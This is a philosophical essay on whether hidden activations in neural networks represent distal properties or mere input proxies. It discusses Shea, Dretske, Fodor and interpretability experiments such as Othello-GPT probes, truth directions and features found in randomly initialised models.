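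Garson has three objections to Schulte's theory. First, constancy is one way of having several routes to the same object, and Schulte's argument for requiring it is really Dretske's argument for requiring several routes. Second, the naturalness condition gives the right answer but has no deeper justification, whereas Dretske's appeal to learning needs no extra principle. Third, the choice between a red speck and a potassium-rich snack is not a distality problem, because both contents concern the same insect and differ only in which property they attribute to it. Schulte can answer the first objection that his theory covers only perceptual states, while Dretske's also covers states that combine several senses. Garson replies that a more general theory is better if it works equally well.

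Schulte's naturalness condition suits networks with fixed weights better than Dretske's appeal to learning, because it does not require the network to keep recruiting new signs. It also makes the answer depend on how much the inputs in one cluster differ from one another, which a researcher can examine.

### Explaining success at a task

Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* offers a general theory called varitel semantics. It begins with a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly, over a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. Outcomes can be stabilised by natural selection, learning, a contribution to the system's own survival, or a designer's intentions. A vehicle's content is the correlation, or the match between two structures, that best explains how the system came to perform its task function.

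Rupert (2021), in a commentary also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, simplifies one of Shea's examples. People learn to sort images into two kinds, and their brains form hidden units that correspond to particular items. The units fall into two clusters, one for each response. The units represent the items because the correlation between them explains why sorting succeeded during training, and that success led to rewards that entrenched the process.

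Suppose the sonar network's stabilised outcome is to answer "cylinder" when a cylinder is present. The cluster's correlation with cylinders directly explains why that answer was right often enough for training to preserve the weights. Its correlation with the profile explains this only because the profile also correlates with cylinders. Shea requires the content to explain success without such an intermediary, which favours the cylinder as the content.

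One could object that a full causal explanation of the network's success still has to include the profile, because the weights operate on input numbers. Shea can reply that the task function is an outcome in the world, and an explanation that stops at the numbers doesn't explain that outcome. This is a good reply if the task is to identify cylinders, but the profile is a stronger candidate for the content if the network only has to reproduce the labels in a data file.

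Rupert questions whether success is the right starting point. He thinks cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour that differ from chance, whether or not they are successes. A person who has been shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. This is neither a success nor a failure, but an explanation of it may well involve representations. Delusions and doodles raise the same difficulty. One could defend the appeal to success by defining success in terms of the person's goals, but that presupposes states that already have content. One could also look for success in the functions that smaller parts of the brain compute, but Rupert doubts that these are precise or stable enough. The objection has less force against the sonar network, because its training scored every output by how close it was to a target.

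### How the verdicts depend on the inputs

For several of these theories, the answer depends on whether the cluster responds to one simple profile or to many unlike profiles of the same cylinder. The sonar network's test scores do not show which it responds to. The table assumes fixed weights and a task of identifying cylinders, except for the consumer theory, where it uses the imaginary ship.

| Theory | One simple profile | Many unlike profiles |
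|---|---|---|
| Usher | the profile | the whole set of profiles |
| Eliasmith | probably the profile | the cylinder, as the simpler cause |
| Dretske | no clear answer | the cylinder, if learning can add new signs |
| Fodor | the profile | the whole set of profiles |
| Millikan and Papineau | a mine | a mine |
| Neander | the cylinder, or something behind it | the cylinder, or something behind it |
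| Schulte | no distal content | a natural property of the cylinder |
| Shea (2018) | the cylinder | the cylinder |

The theories that make the content distal in both columns all rely on function, so the content they assign is only as definite as the function. The function of a frog's tongue is much clearer than that of a layer of a network.

### Do detectors represent anything?

Researchers in machine learning usually mean something weaker by "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word. In the first, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. In the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could use, such as one that a simple linear classifier can read. In the third,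 the system must use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank the three, since each suits a different kind of research.

The first sense, which they describe as common in machine learning, does not raise the distality problem because it allows a state to have many contents at once. In their example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of a texture. For the same reason, this sense gives no basis for calling an activation a mistake. A person wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, yet the visual system carries just as much information as before.

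Researchers run into problems when they draw conclusions about the world from evidence about representations in this weak sense. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that larger models represent things in increasingly similar ways because they all approach the structure of one underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing which pairs of inputs two models treat as similar, but Landau and Keren object that such comparisons cannot show what the models represent. Two sonar networks could group echoes identically whether both represented metal or both represented profiles. Landau and Keren recommend studying what role the activations play in a particular task and which later parts of the model use them.

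William Ramsey would deny that even use is enough to make a state a representation. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he argues that a state that something reliably activates, and that then causes a response, is only a link in a causal chain. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger and makes the gun fire, but it does not represent the trigger. By this standard, a complete description of the sonar cluster is that it passes activity from certain inputs to a certain output. Saying that it represents either metal or a profile adds nothing to that description.

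Shea's theory suggests the reply that a purely causal description explains each output but not why the outputs are so often correct, or what networks with different input codes, such as Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, have in common. Ramsey could answer that the clusters in those networks merely carried information about the same colours. The dispute would then be about whether a state that can be wrong about something needs to do more than a detector does.

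Frances Egan accepts representational language but gives it a smaller role. On her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, in this case a function from 60 numbers to two. A content such as *metal cylinder* is a gloss that the theorist adds to connect the computation with the ability it is meant to explain. A navy engineer might choose *mine* and an acoustics researcher might choose *echo with a certain profile*, and neither would have missed a fact about the network.

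The main difficulty with this view is that whether an activation counts as an error depends on the gloss. When a boulder returns a cylinder-like echo, the activation is a mistake on the engineer's gloss but correct on the researcher's. Egan can reply that a gloss is not arbitrary, because it has to suit the system's usual environment and the ability in question. The choice of gloss also makes no difference to the mechanism. The engineer and the researcher could agree about which inputs activate the cluster and how it affects the output, and so about how the network will respond to the next boulder.

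A theorist who rejects Egan's general view may still conclude that some clusters have no determinate content. Dretske came close to saying this about detectors that have only one way of detecting their object. The indeterminacy can be slight, as when it is indeterminate whether a cluster represents *metal cylinder* or *hollow metal cylinder*. It can also be greater, so that it is indeterminate whether the cluster represents the object or the input. If the sonar cluster is indeterminate in the second way, there is no fact about whether the hidden layer misrepresents anything when it responds to the boulder. The output "cylinder" is still wrong, because Gorman and Sejnowski decided what that unit stands for.

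## Which experiments separate a distal property from a proxy?

Recordings of hidden activations could show whether the sonar cluster responds to one echo profile or to many. Experiments can also show how a cluster affects the output and, when two properties usually occur together, which one it responds to. Inferring a cluster's content from these findings is harder.

### Harding's three criteria

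Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers often place on representation and designs a test for each. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if:

1. it carries information about the property;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task;
3. an activation can misrepresent the property.

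The test for information is a probe. The researcher trains it on activations from labelled inputs and checks it on inputs left out of its training. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*). If half the objects are cylinders, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.7 bits about cylinders.

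To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the property, the predictions that depend on it should get worse. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have disturbed something else.

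The third test tries to correct a model's mistake. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a test that induces an error instead. The researcher takes activations from an input that has the property, inserts them while the model processes an input that lacks it, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property.

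Some philosophers omit the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant because the paper's conditions for belief-like states already include accuracy and use.

For the sonar cluster, though, *metal cylinder* and *echo profile* differ in what counts as misrepresentation. When a boulder returns a cylinder-like echo, a probe for metal gives a false reading, while a probe for the profile gives a true one. Changing the activation until the metal probe reads "rock" would correct the output, but the profile reading leaves nothing to correct. This seems to favour metal only because the researcher scores the output by what the object was. Harding's tests take the task as given, including the standard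 for a good output.

The tests also require the researcher to change how the layer registers one property without changing how it registers the others. No change to the activation can do this if the layer registers metal only by registering the profile. Harding suggests looking for inputs that have one property without the other. If the properties are so closely correlated that neither can vary without the other, she allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent.

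### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of probes and interventions uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" with a legal move. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and its vocabulary was 60 tile names.

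The model's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02%, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

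They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer of their own, misclassified 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained copy of the model, nonlinear probes misclassified at least 25.4%.

These results show that the layer contains information about the board state, but not that the model computed that state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that the activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and that a powerful probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board from that list. The untrained copy partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe did badly on its activations even though they also preserve some information about the moves. But training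 might have stored the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations. They adjusted them in small steps until the probe classified a chosen tile as a different colour, then repeated this in each later layer. They then counted the model's errors, which were predicted moves that were illegal on the altered board and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the intervention, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions scored against the same altered boards.

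In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors with the intervention, compared with 2.59 without it. These cases are especially informative because the intervention cannot have worked by giving the model the activations of some other game, yet its effect on the output followed the rules for the altered board.

### Mine and yours

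The gap between linear and nonlinear probes depended on how the researchers labelled the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). A linear probe then classified 99.6% of tiles correctly at the best layer. With the labels "black" and "white", its accuracy never exceeded about 75%.

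Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = owner × player to move

A linear probe can add these two numbers but not multiply them, so it can read the owner, but not the colour, from a layer that registers both. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, so part of the first probes' success came from computation in the probe, as Goldstein and Levinstein's objection suggests. That multiplication takes much less computation than working out the board from the moves.

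Nanda and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single addition in each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here *x* is the activation, *d* is the direction the probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Without the change, the average was about 2.7 in both cases. The directions used to read the board could therefore also be used to alter the predictions. This is good evidence that later layers use ownership itself, not just something from which a probe can calculate it.

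Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer of the model than the complete board could. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when few tiles are empty and more of the empty ones are legal moves. Interventions on the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model probably had more than one way to compute legal moves.

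*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work as supporting a two-step process, in which the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout. They report matching the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that the features of different models are closely similar. This similarity makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that each network uses it.

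### Boards or sets of legal moves

The activations might represent the set of legal next moves rather than the board. These two possibilities are usually hard to tell apart because the board determines which moves are legal. But different boards can allow the same moves, and the same board can be reached by more than one sequence of moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that makes use of such cases. They assign 0 or 1 at random to each possible state, such as each board, and train the model a little further on a few examples labelled this way. They then look at its predictions for new inputs and repeat the procedure with many random assignments. Two measures summarise the results:

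respecting state = Pr(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr(same prediction | different states)

A model that generalises by board should score highly on both. A model that gives every input the same prediction would always treat inputs with the same state alike, but it would never distinguish inputs with different states.

Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tended only weakly to generalise by board and tended instead to group games by their legal next moves. Similarly, a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data.

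This result counts against the claim that the model groups games mainly by board. It does not overturn the findings from the interventions, because the two experiments measure different things. Further training changes the weights, and it may draw mostly on whatever is easiest to read near the output, where the legal moves have to be available. A network could compute the board halfway through and still generalise in this way. An intermediate layer might therefore represent the board, and a later one the set of legal moves.

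The board is also not distal in the way that metal is, because the rules and the list of moves determine it completely. Two games with the same moves always produce the same board, whereas a boulder and a metal cylinder might return the same echo. The Othello experiments separate the board from simpler features of the list, such as which moves often follow one another. They cannot separate it from every property of the input, because the board is itself a complicated property of the input.

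### How much the proxy already predicts

Probe scores are easier to interpret when the researcher knows how well a proxy would have done alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. The score then becomes a share of the distance between them:

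share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on models that combine the results of several scientific studies. Each model receives the studies' estimates and their sampling variances, which measure how much chance affects each estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model must also infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which is not given in the input. Garg probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on both the sampling variances and the differences in true effects, and set the floor using the sampling variances alone.

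When the test data changed so that chance played a larger part, the largest model's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop reflected the data and not the model's activations. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the model's score went from 78% of the way between floor and ceiling to 82%.

The sonar network would need a similar comparison. If the energies in three frequency bands predict whether an object is metal almost as well as a probe on the hidden layer, the probe is poor evidence that the layer represents anything more than those energies. Garg also re-examined four influential studies that had reported representations of geography, the Othello board, truth, and user demographics in language models. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

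The sonar network's hidden activations cannot contain more information about metal than its 60 input numbers do. Even a probe that reaches this ceiling shows only that the layer has kept all the echo's information about metal.

### Crossing the property with its proxy

A more direct method is to find or construct inputs in which the property and the proxy come apart. Suppose that researchers test a sonar cluster on metal and rock, each with both kinds of echo. The invented figures below show how often the cluster is active:

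| Object | Metal-like echo | Rock-like echo |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 92% | 15% |
| Rock | 88% | 7% |

A metal-like echo is the usual one for metal and an unusual one for rock. To find the effect of the echo, one compares the columns within each row and averages the differences:

[(92 − 15) + (88 − 7)] / 2 = 79 points

The effect of the material comes from comparing the rows within each column:

[(92 − 88) + (15 − 7)] / 2 = 6 points

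An ordinary test set consists almost entirely of metal with its usual echo and rock with its usual echo. The cluster is active for 92% of the metal and 7% of the rock, a difference of 85 points. The echo accounts for 79 of those points and the material for 6, but the ordinary test set can't be used to separate the two effects, because a cluster with 79 points for the material and 6 for the echo would give the same 92% and 7%.

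The network receives only the echo, so the remaining 6 points must come from other features of the echoes, which the researchers did not match when they sorted the echoes into two kinds. The difference does not show that the cluster detects metal directly. An effect of 79 points for metal would have ruled out this echo profile as an explanation but not every other feature of the echoes, because this kind of experiment tests the property only against the proxy that the researchers chose to vary.

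The table shows which of these two candidates the cluster is sensitive to, but not what the cluster represents. Usher's theory and Fodor's would both favour the profile, since it has the stronger and more basic connection with the activation. On a theory that ties content to function, the cluster may still represent metal, in which case it misrepresents the 88% of rocks that activate it as metal.

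The cluster could still have been useful for detecting metal during training. Suppose that 95% of the metal objects and 95% of the rocks in training returned their usual echoes. The cluster would then have been active for 88% of the metal objects (0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 15%) and 11% of the rocks (0.05 × 88% + 0.95 × 7%). That difference could explain why training preserved the cluster. Unusual echoes were rare in training, but the experiment gives them the same weight as the usual ones.

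If this defence is accepted, no pattern of errors in the table could refute the claim about function, so evidence for that claim has to come from what training rewarded.

### Tanks, textures and shapes

The researchers in the tank anecdote had no photographs of tanks in the afternoon or empty woods in the morning, which would have exposed the proxy. The story's origin is doubtful. Gwern Branwen has collected many published versions and found that they disagree about who trained the network and whether the crucial difference was the weather, the time of day or the film.

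In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, chose it about 22% of the time. After training on pictures with randomly altered textures, the same kind of network chose the shape about 81% of the time. Its preference for texture therefore came from the training images and was not a necessary result of its design.

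Tom Burgert and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2025. A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but the network might depend heavily on both. So the team weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the networks relied mainly on *local* shape, such as the outlines of small parts, and less on texture than the earlier work had suggested. The two results are compatible if a network can follow a strong texture over shape in an artificial picture even when it relies more on shape in ordinary photographs.

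Neither experiment separates a distal property from features of the image, because an outline in a photograph is as proximal as a patch of fur. Even a network that always classified by shape could respond to a dog-shaped balloon as strongly as to a dog. Shape is therefore still a proxy, although it is a better guide than texture to the animal in most photographs.

### Truth and what someone would say

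Researchers have also looked for directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. The usual alternative explanations are that such a direction tracks how probable a statement is as text or whether some person would assert it. True statements are often more probable and more widely asserted, so a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could pick up either property instead of truth.

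In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark examined LLaMA models on simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They included negated statements, for which truth and probability were negatively correlated, so a probe that only tracked probability would have done badly on them. They also found that adding a truth direction to the activations could make a model treat false statements as true, and that subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is evidence that the activations carry information about truth and that the model uses it.

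In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann retested probes that other researchers had trained on true and false statements. The probes failed to generalise to statements of the same kind with "not" inserted, so they had not found truth in general.

Another method dispenses with labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to look for a probe that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. If *p* is its reading for the statement and *q* its reading for the negation, training minimises

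(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probe's readings for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that properties other than truth also behave this way. For example, if most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation.

Later in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made the objection precise by proving that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the consistency condition. They also showed that the method can find such features in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, the method could find a probe that detected which word was present. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it could find a probe for Alice's opinion. The second experiment has a crossed design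 like the sonar table, since Alice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The hypothesis that a cluster represents *accepted by informed people* rather than *true* is especially difficult to exclude. Researchers label statements as true or false by consulting reference works and what informed people accept, so the two properties almost always coincide in their data. Separating them would require statements that informed people are mistaken about, and researchers seldom have a list of those. The difference could matter a great deal for questions whose answers are not yet known.

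Even a direction that tracked truth perfectly might not amount to belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes a concept or proposition that is active in a system from the system's attitude towards it. A model might treat the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. A truth direction could help identify beliefs only if the model uses it differently from a direction for, say, "true in this story".

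### The same feature in several languages and media

The most encouraging evidence for distal content is a feature that responds to the same thing in very different forms. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". These images have little in common at the pixel level.

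In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge. They found it with a sparse autoencoder trained only on activations from text, so they had not selected the direction for its response to photographs. Strengthening the direction made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claim to be the bridge.

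Such findings rule out any proxy that exists in only one form, such as an English spelling or a patch of orange paint. They also fit Dretske's argument from several routes, because the bridge is a simple common factor behind inputs that otherwise differ. Fodor's theory could support the same conclusion only if the list of routes remained open. In practice the list has limits. For example, Karne's directions detected a Serbian sentence in one alphabet but missed it in the other.

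A common factor need not be the object, however. Captions connect pictures of spiders with the word "spider", and a model trained on captions might respond to a *topic*, meaning whatever people describe with certain words. Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP's classification followed the label rather than the object, identifying the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

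If the content is *iPod*, the model misrepresented the apple. If it is *something to do with iPods*, the model represented the picture correctly, and its mistake was using that content to name the object. A better test would vary the device and its name separately, using pictures that include iPods without any writing and other objects with the word "iPod" on them. Researchers would record the feature's response as well as the model's final answer. A feature that responded to the device but not the word would be a better candidate for representing the device. However, it would respond to fewer forms, and the response to many forms was the original reason for thinking that the feature's content was distal.

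## Does the content depend on what the network was trained to do?

On a historical view of content, a cluster represents a property partly because that property shaped the cluster during training. The sonar cluster would represent metal cylinders because responding to cylinders reduced the network's errors, so training kept the weights that produce the response. Shea defends such a view, arguing that properties shared by the training samples cause the cluster to form and explain why the network is right about new samples. He adds that these properties let an observer predict which new samples it will get right.

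The view has two consequences that may seem odd. A network with random weights represents nothing, however much information its activations carry about the input, and two networks with identical weights can represent different things.

### Information before training

In Shea's sense, a state carries information about a property if the presence of the state changes the property's probability:

Pr(property | state) ≠ Pr(property)

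A hidden unit with random weights can separate some inputs from others without any training. Suppose an untrained unit receives four invented inputs, A to D, and its starting weights are 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5. Its activations are 0.24 for A, −0.51 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.38 for D. If the four inputs are equally common, the probability that the input is C or D is 50% before we know the activation and 100% once we know it exceeds 0.3.

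Shea holds that such a unit carries information but represents nothing, and he uses NETtalk to show what training adds. Before training, its hidden layer had no clusters relevant to pronunciation. The groups for vowels and consonants appeared only with training, and the output layer then used the difference between them to choose speech sounds. According to Shea's earlier theory, infotel semantics, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains why training made the system behave as it does. On this theory, the two groups represent *vowel* and *consonant*.

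Shea thinks that Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence gives the same result, because the network would not have acquired the vowel cluster's correlation with certain letter shapes if the correlation with vowels had not been useful. This claim is about dependence during training. Once the weights are fixed, the correlation with vowels seems to depend on the correlation with letter shapes, because the network can respond to vowels only through the letters it receives. The argument therefore relies heavily on the network's history.

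### Fodor's puzzle about new representations

If an untrained network has no representations in its hidden layer, training must be able to create them. Fodor argued in the 1970s that learning cannot create basic representations. He thought that learning a concept meant testing a hypothesis about what falls under it, and that a learner must be able to represent a hypothesis before testing it. Learning could therefore combine old concepts into new ones but never add a basic one. Since most concepts expressed by single words seem to have no definition in simpler terms, he concluded that they are innate, even the concept of a carburettor.

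Fodor also thought that neural networks did not solve the problem. Their advocates describe representations as distributed, and he asked what they are distributed over. He argued that if they are distributed over neurons, the claim is only about how a brain implements its representations. If they are distributed over other representations, the claim is just another version of the idea that concepts are built out of simpler ones, a project he thought had failed.

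Shea replies that representations can be distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. Backpropagation changes each weight according to the activations and the errors, so it exploits correlations between them, but it is not an inference with the activations as premises. One can explain how the vowel cluster arose without attributing content to the hidden units it arose from. Shea still counts the process as learning because it extracts regularities from the samples, unlike a bump on the head that happens to produce a new concept.

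Other philosophers had described how existing concepts could help to cause a new one without becoming parts of it. Shea's reply is more radical, because it doesn't require the explanation of how the new concept arises to mention contents at all. NETtalk's input layer represented strings of text from the start, but these representations contributed only as causes, and training did not define *vowel* as a complicated property of the strings.

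He finds the same pattern in a theory of how infants learn to recognise faces. Half an hour after birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. This bias provides views of faces that a second system uses to learn to recognise a particular person, John. The infant's visual signals carried information about John from the beginning, but no state represented him until the infant had learned to group different views of him and could respond to him in particular.

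The modellers decided which speech sound each of NETtalk's output patterns stood for, so a defender of Fodor might object that contents enter the network's training through its targets. But the targets did not include the category *vowel*, and Shea also mentions competitive networks, which learn to group their inputs without any targets. Fodor later accepted that concept learning can involve an automatic step other than hypothesis testing, but maintained that innate constraints determine how that step works. A network's design and learning rule do constrain which clusters can form, but this is a much weaker claim than that the clusters existed before training.

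### Labelled features in random networks

Untrained networks turn out to contain many states that an interpreter would label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Transformers are the standard design for such models. The team compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones:

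- the original models as they were before any training;
- models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- models with random weights everywhere except in the layers that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back.

They also ran the trained models on meaningless input, in which each occurrence of a token was represented by a new list of random numbers. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model then labelled the features and, in the fuzzing test, judged whether marked tokens fitted a label. The score was the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, with 0.5 expected by chance.

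In the largest model the team studied, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for meaningless input were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with 2023 work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues also found in 2024 that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

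The features of the random language models were mostly simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here *pₜ* is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. Scores rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed generally lower in the random models. One feature of a random model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes, which have only the word in common. A token enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights apparently preserve enough of that list for an autoencoder to recover it.

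In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models and randomized parts of the autoencoders instead. The researchers fixed either the directions or the patterns of activation at random starting values, or let the directions move only a little. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

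A defender of the historical view can use these results to show that a good label is weak evidence of representation. The "trainers" feature carries information about a word, but no training gave it that function. Someone who thinks carrying information is enough for representation can reply that the feature does represent the word, and that training only adds more abstract contents. Heap and colleagues claim only that we can't tell from the scores whether a feature reflects learned computation.

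The results don't show whether the feature's content depends on the network's training history or on how the network uses the feature now. A random language model predicts text badly, so its later layers don't use the "trainers" feature to get anything right. A theory based entirely on present use would therefore deny that the feature has content, just as a theory based on history would. Testing between the two kinds of theory requires a network that performs well but has no training history.

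### Two networks with the same weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by coincidence, an exact physical duplicate of himself. This "swampman" would behave just as Davidson did, but on historical theories its internal states would have no content.

The sonar network with 12 hidden units has 744 connection weights, 720 into the hidden layer and 24 out of it. A second network could get the same weights by chance, from a computer that draws 744 numbers at random. If each weight could take only 16 values, the probability of this would be about one in 10⁸⁹⁶. Both networks would respond identically to a boulder that returns a cylinder-like echo. On the historical view, the trained network misrepresents the boulder, while the random one does not represent it at all.

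The objection to the historical view relies on the widely held principle that the past affects the future only through the present. The twins' present states are the same, so a difference in content between them cannot affect what they do. An interpreter could also find clusters in the chance twin by plotting samples it classifies correctly, and assign contents to them by Shea's usual rule.

Shea accepts that an interpreter could do this but thinks there would be less reason to. His main reason for attributing content was to explain how a network extends its success from training samples to new ones. The chance twin has no training samples, so there is no such success to explain. An interpreter could describe its clusters as groups of input patterns without mentioning the objects behind them.

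This reply may rely too much on one question. The chance twin would still classify most echoes from metal cylinders correctly, and someone might want to know why its answers fit the objects so well. The weights explain each answer, and coincidence explains why the network has those weights, but neither explanation includes what the correctly classified objects have in common. An advocate of present use can say that content is still needed to describe that pattern.

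Another reply is that nothing inside the chance twin connects it with sonar in particular, whereas the trained network's history does connect that network with sonar. The same 60 numbers could come from a sonar or from another instrument, such as one that measures the light reflected by minerals, and the twin might sort either kind of input usefully. Shea makes a similar point about a chess computer that someone uses to plan military strategy. The advocate of present use can answer that connecting the twin to a sonar would fix its content, but then the content would change whenever someone connected it to a different instrument.

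Millikan defends historical categories by comparing them with biological species, whose members must share ancestors. Knowing an animal's species supports many predictions about it, and knowing how engineers trained a network likewise supports predictions about where it will succeed. Shea objects that this shows only that history is good evidence of content. History could be evidence of some present property that determines the content. He also considers a compromise on which anything physically similar to a system with the right history has the same content, but this again raises the question of why the present similarity isn't enough on its own. He concludes only that content may depend partly on history and that the swampman does not refute theories on which it does.

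On Shea's 2018 theory, as Landau and Keren describe it, a new swampman has no settled contents, but it acquires them as it learns from feedback and some of its patterns of behaviour become stable. The chance twin could acquire content in the same way, even if feedback changed its weights very little because its answers were already good. An engineer who generated networks at random, tested them on echoes and kept the best would also give the chosen network a history of selection. Copying a trained network's file is a different case, because the copy's weights result from the original's training.

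### What text prediction selects for

Gorman and Sejnowski labeled the echoes that came from the cylinder when they trained their network. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of a language model's training, no one needs to label the outputs, because the target is the next token in the text. If the model gives that token probability *p*, its loss is −log₂ *p*, and training changes the weights to reduce the average loss. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with natural selection, since weights that reduce the loss persist much as traits that improve fitness do. Unlike mutations, the weight changes are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think that both training and natural selection can give a system a goal and a standard for failure.

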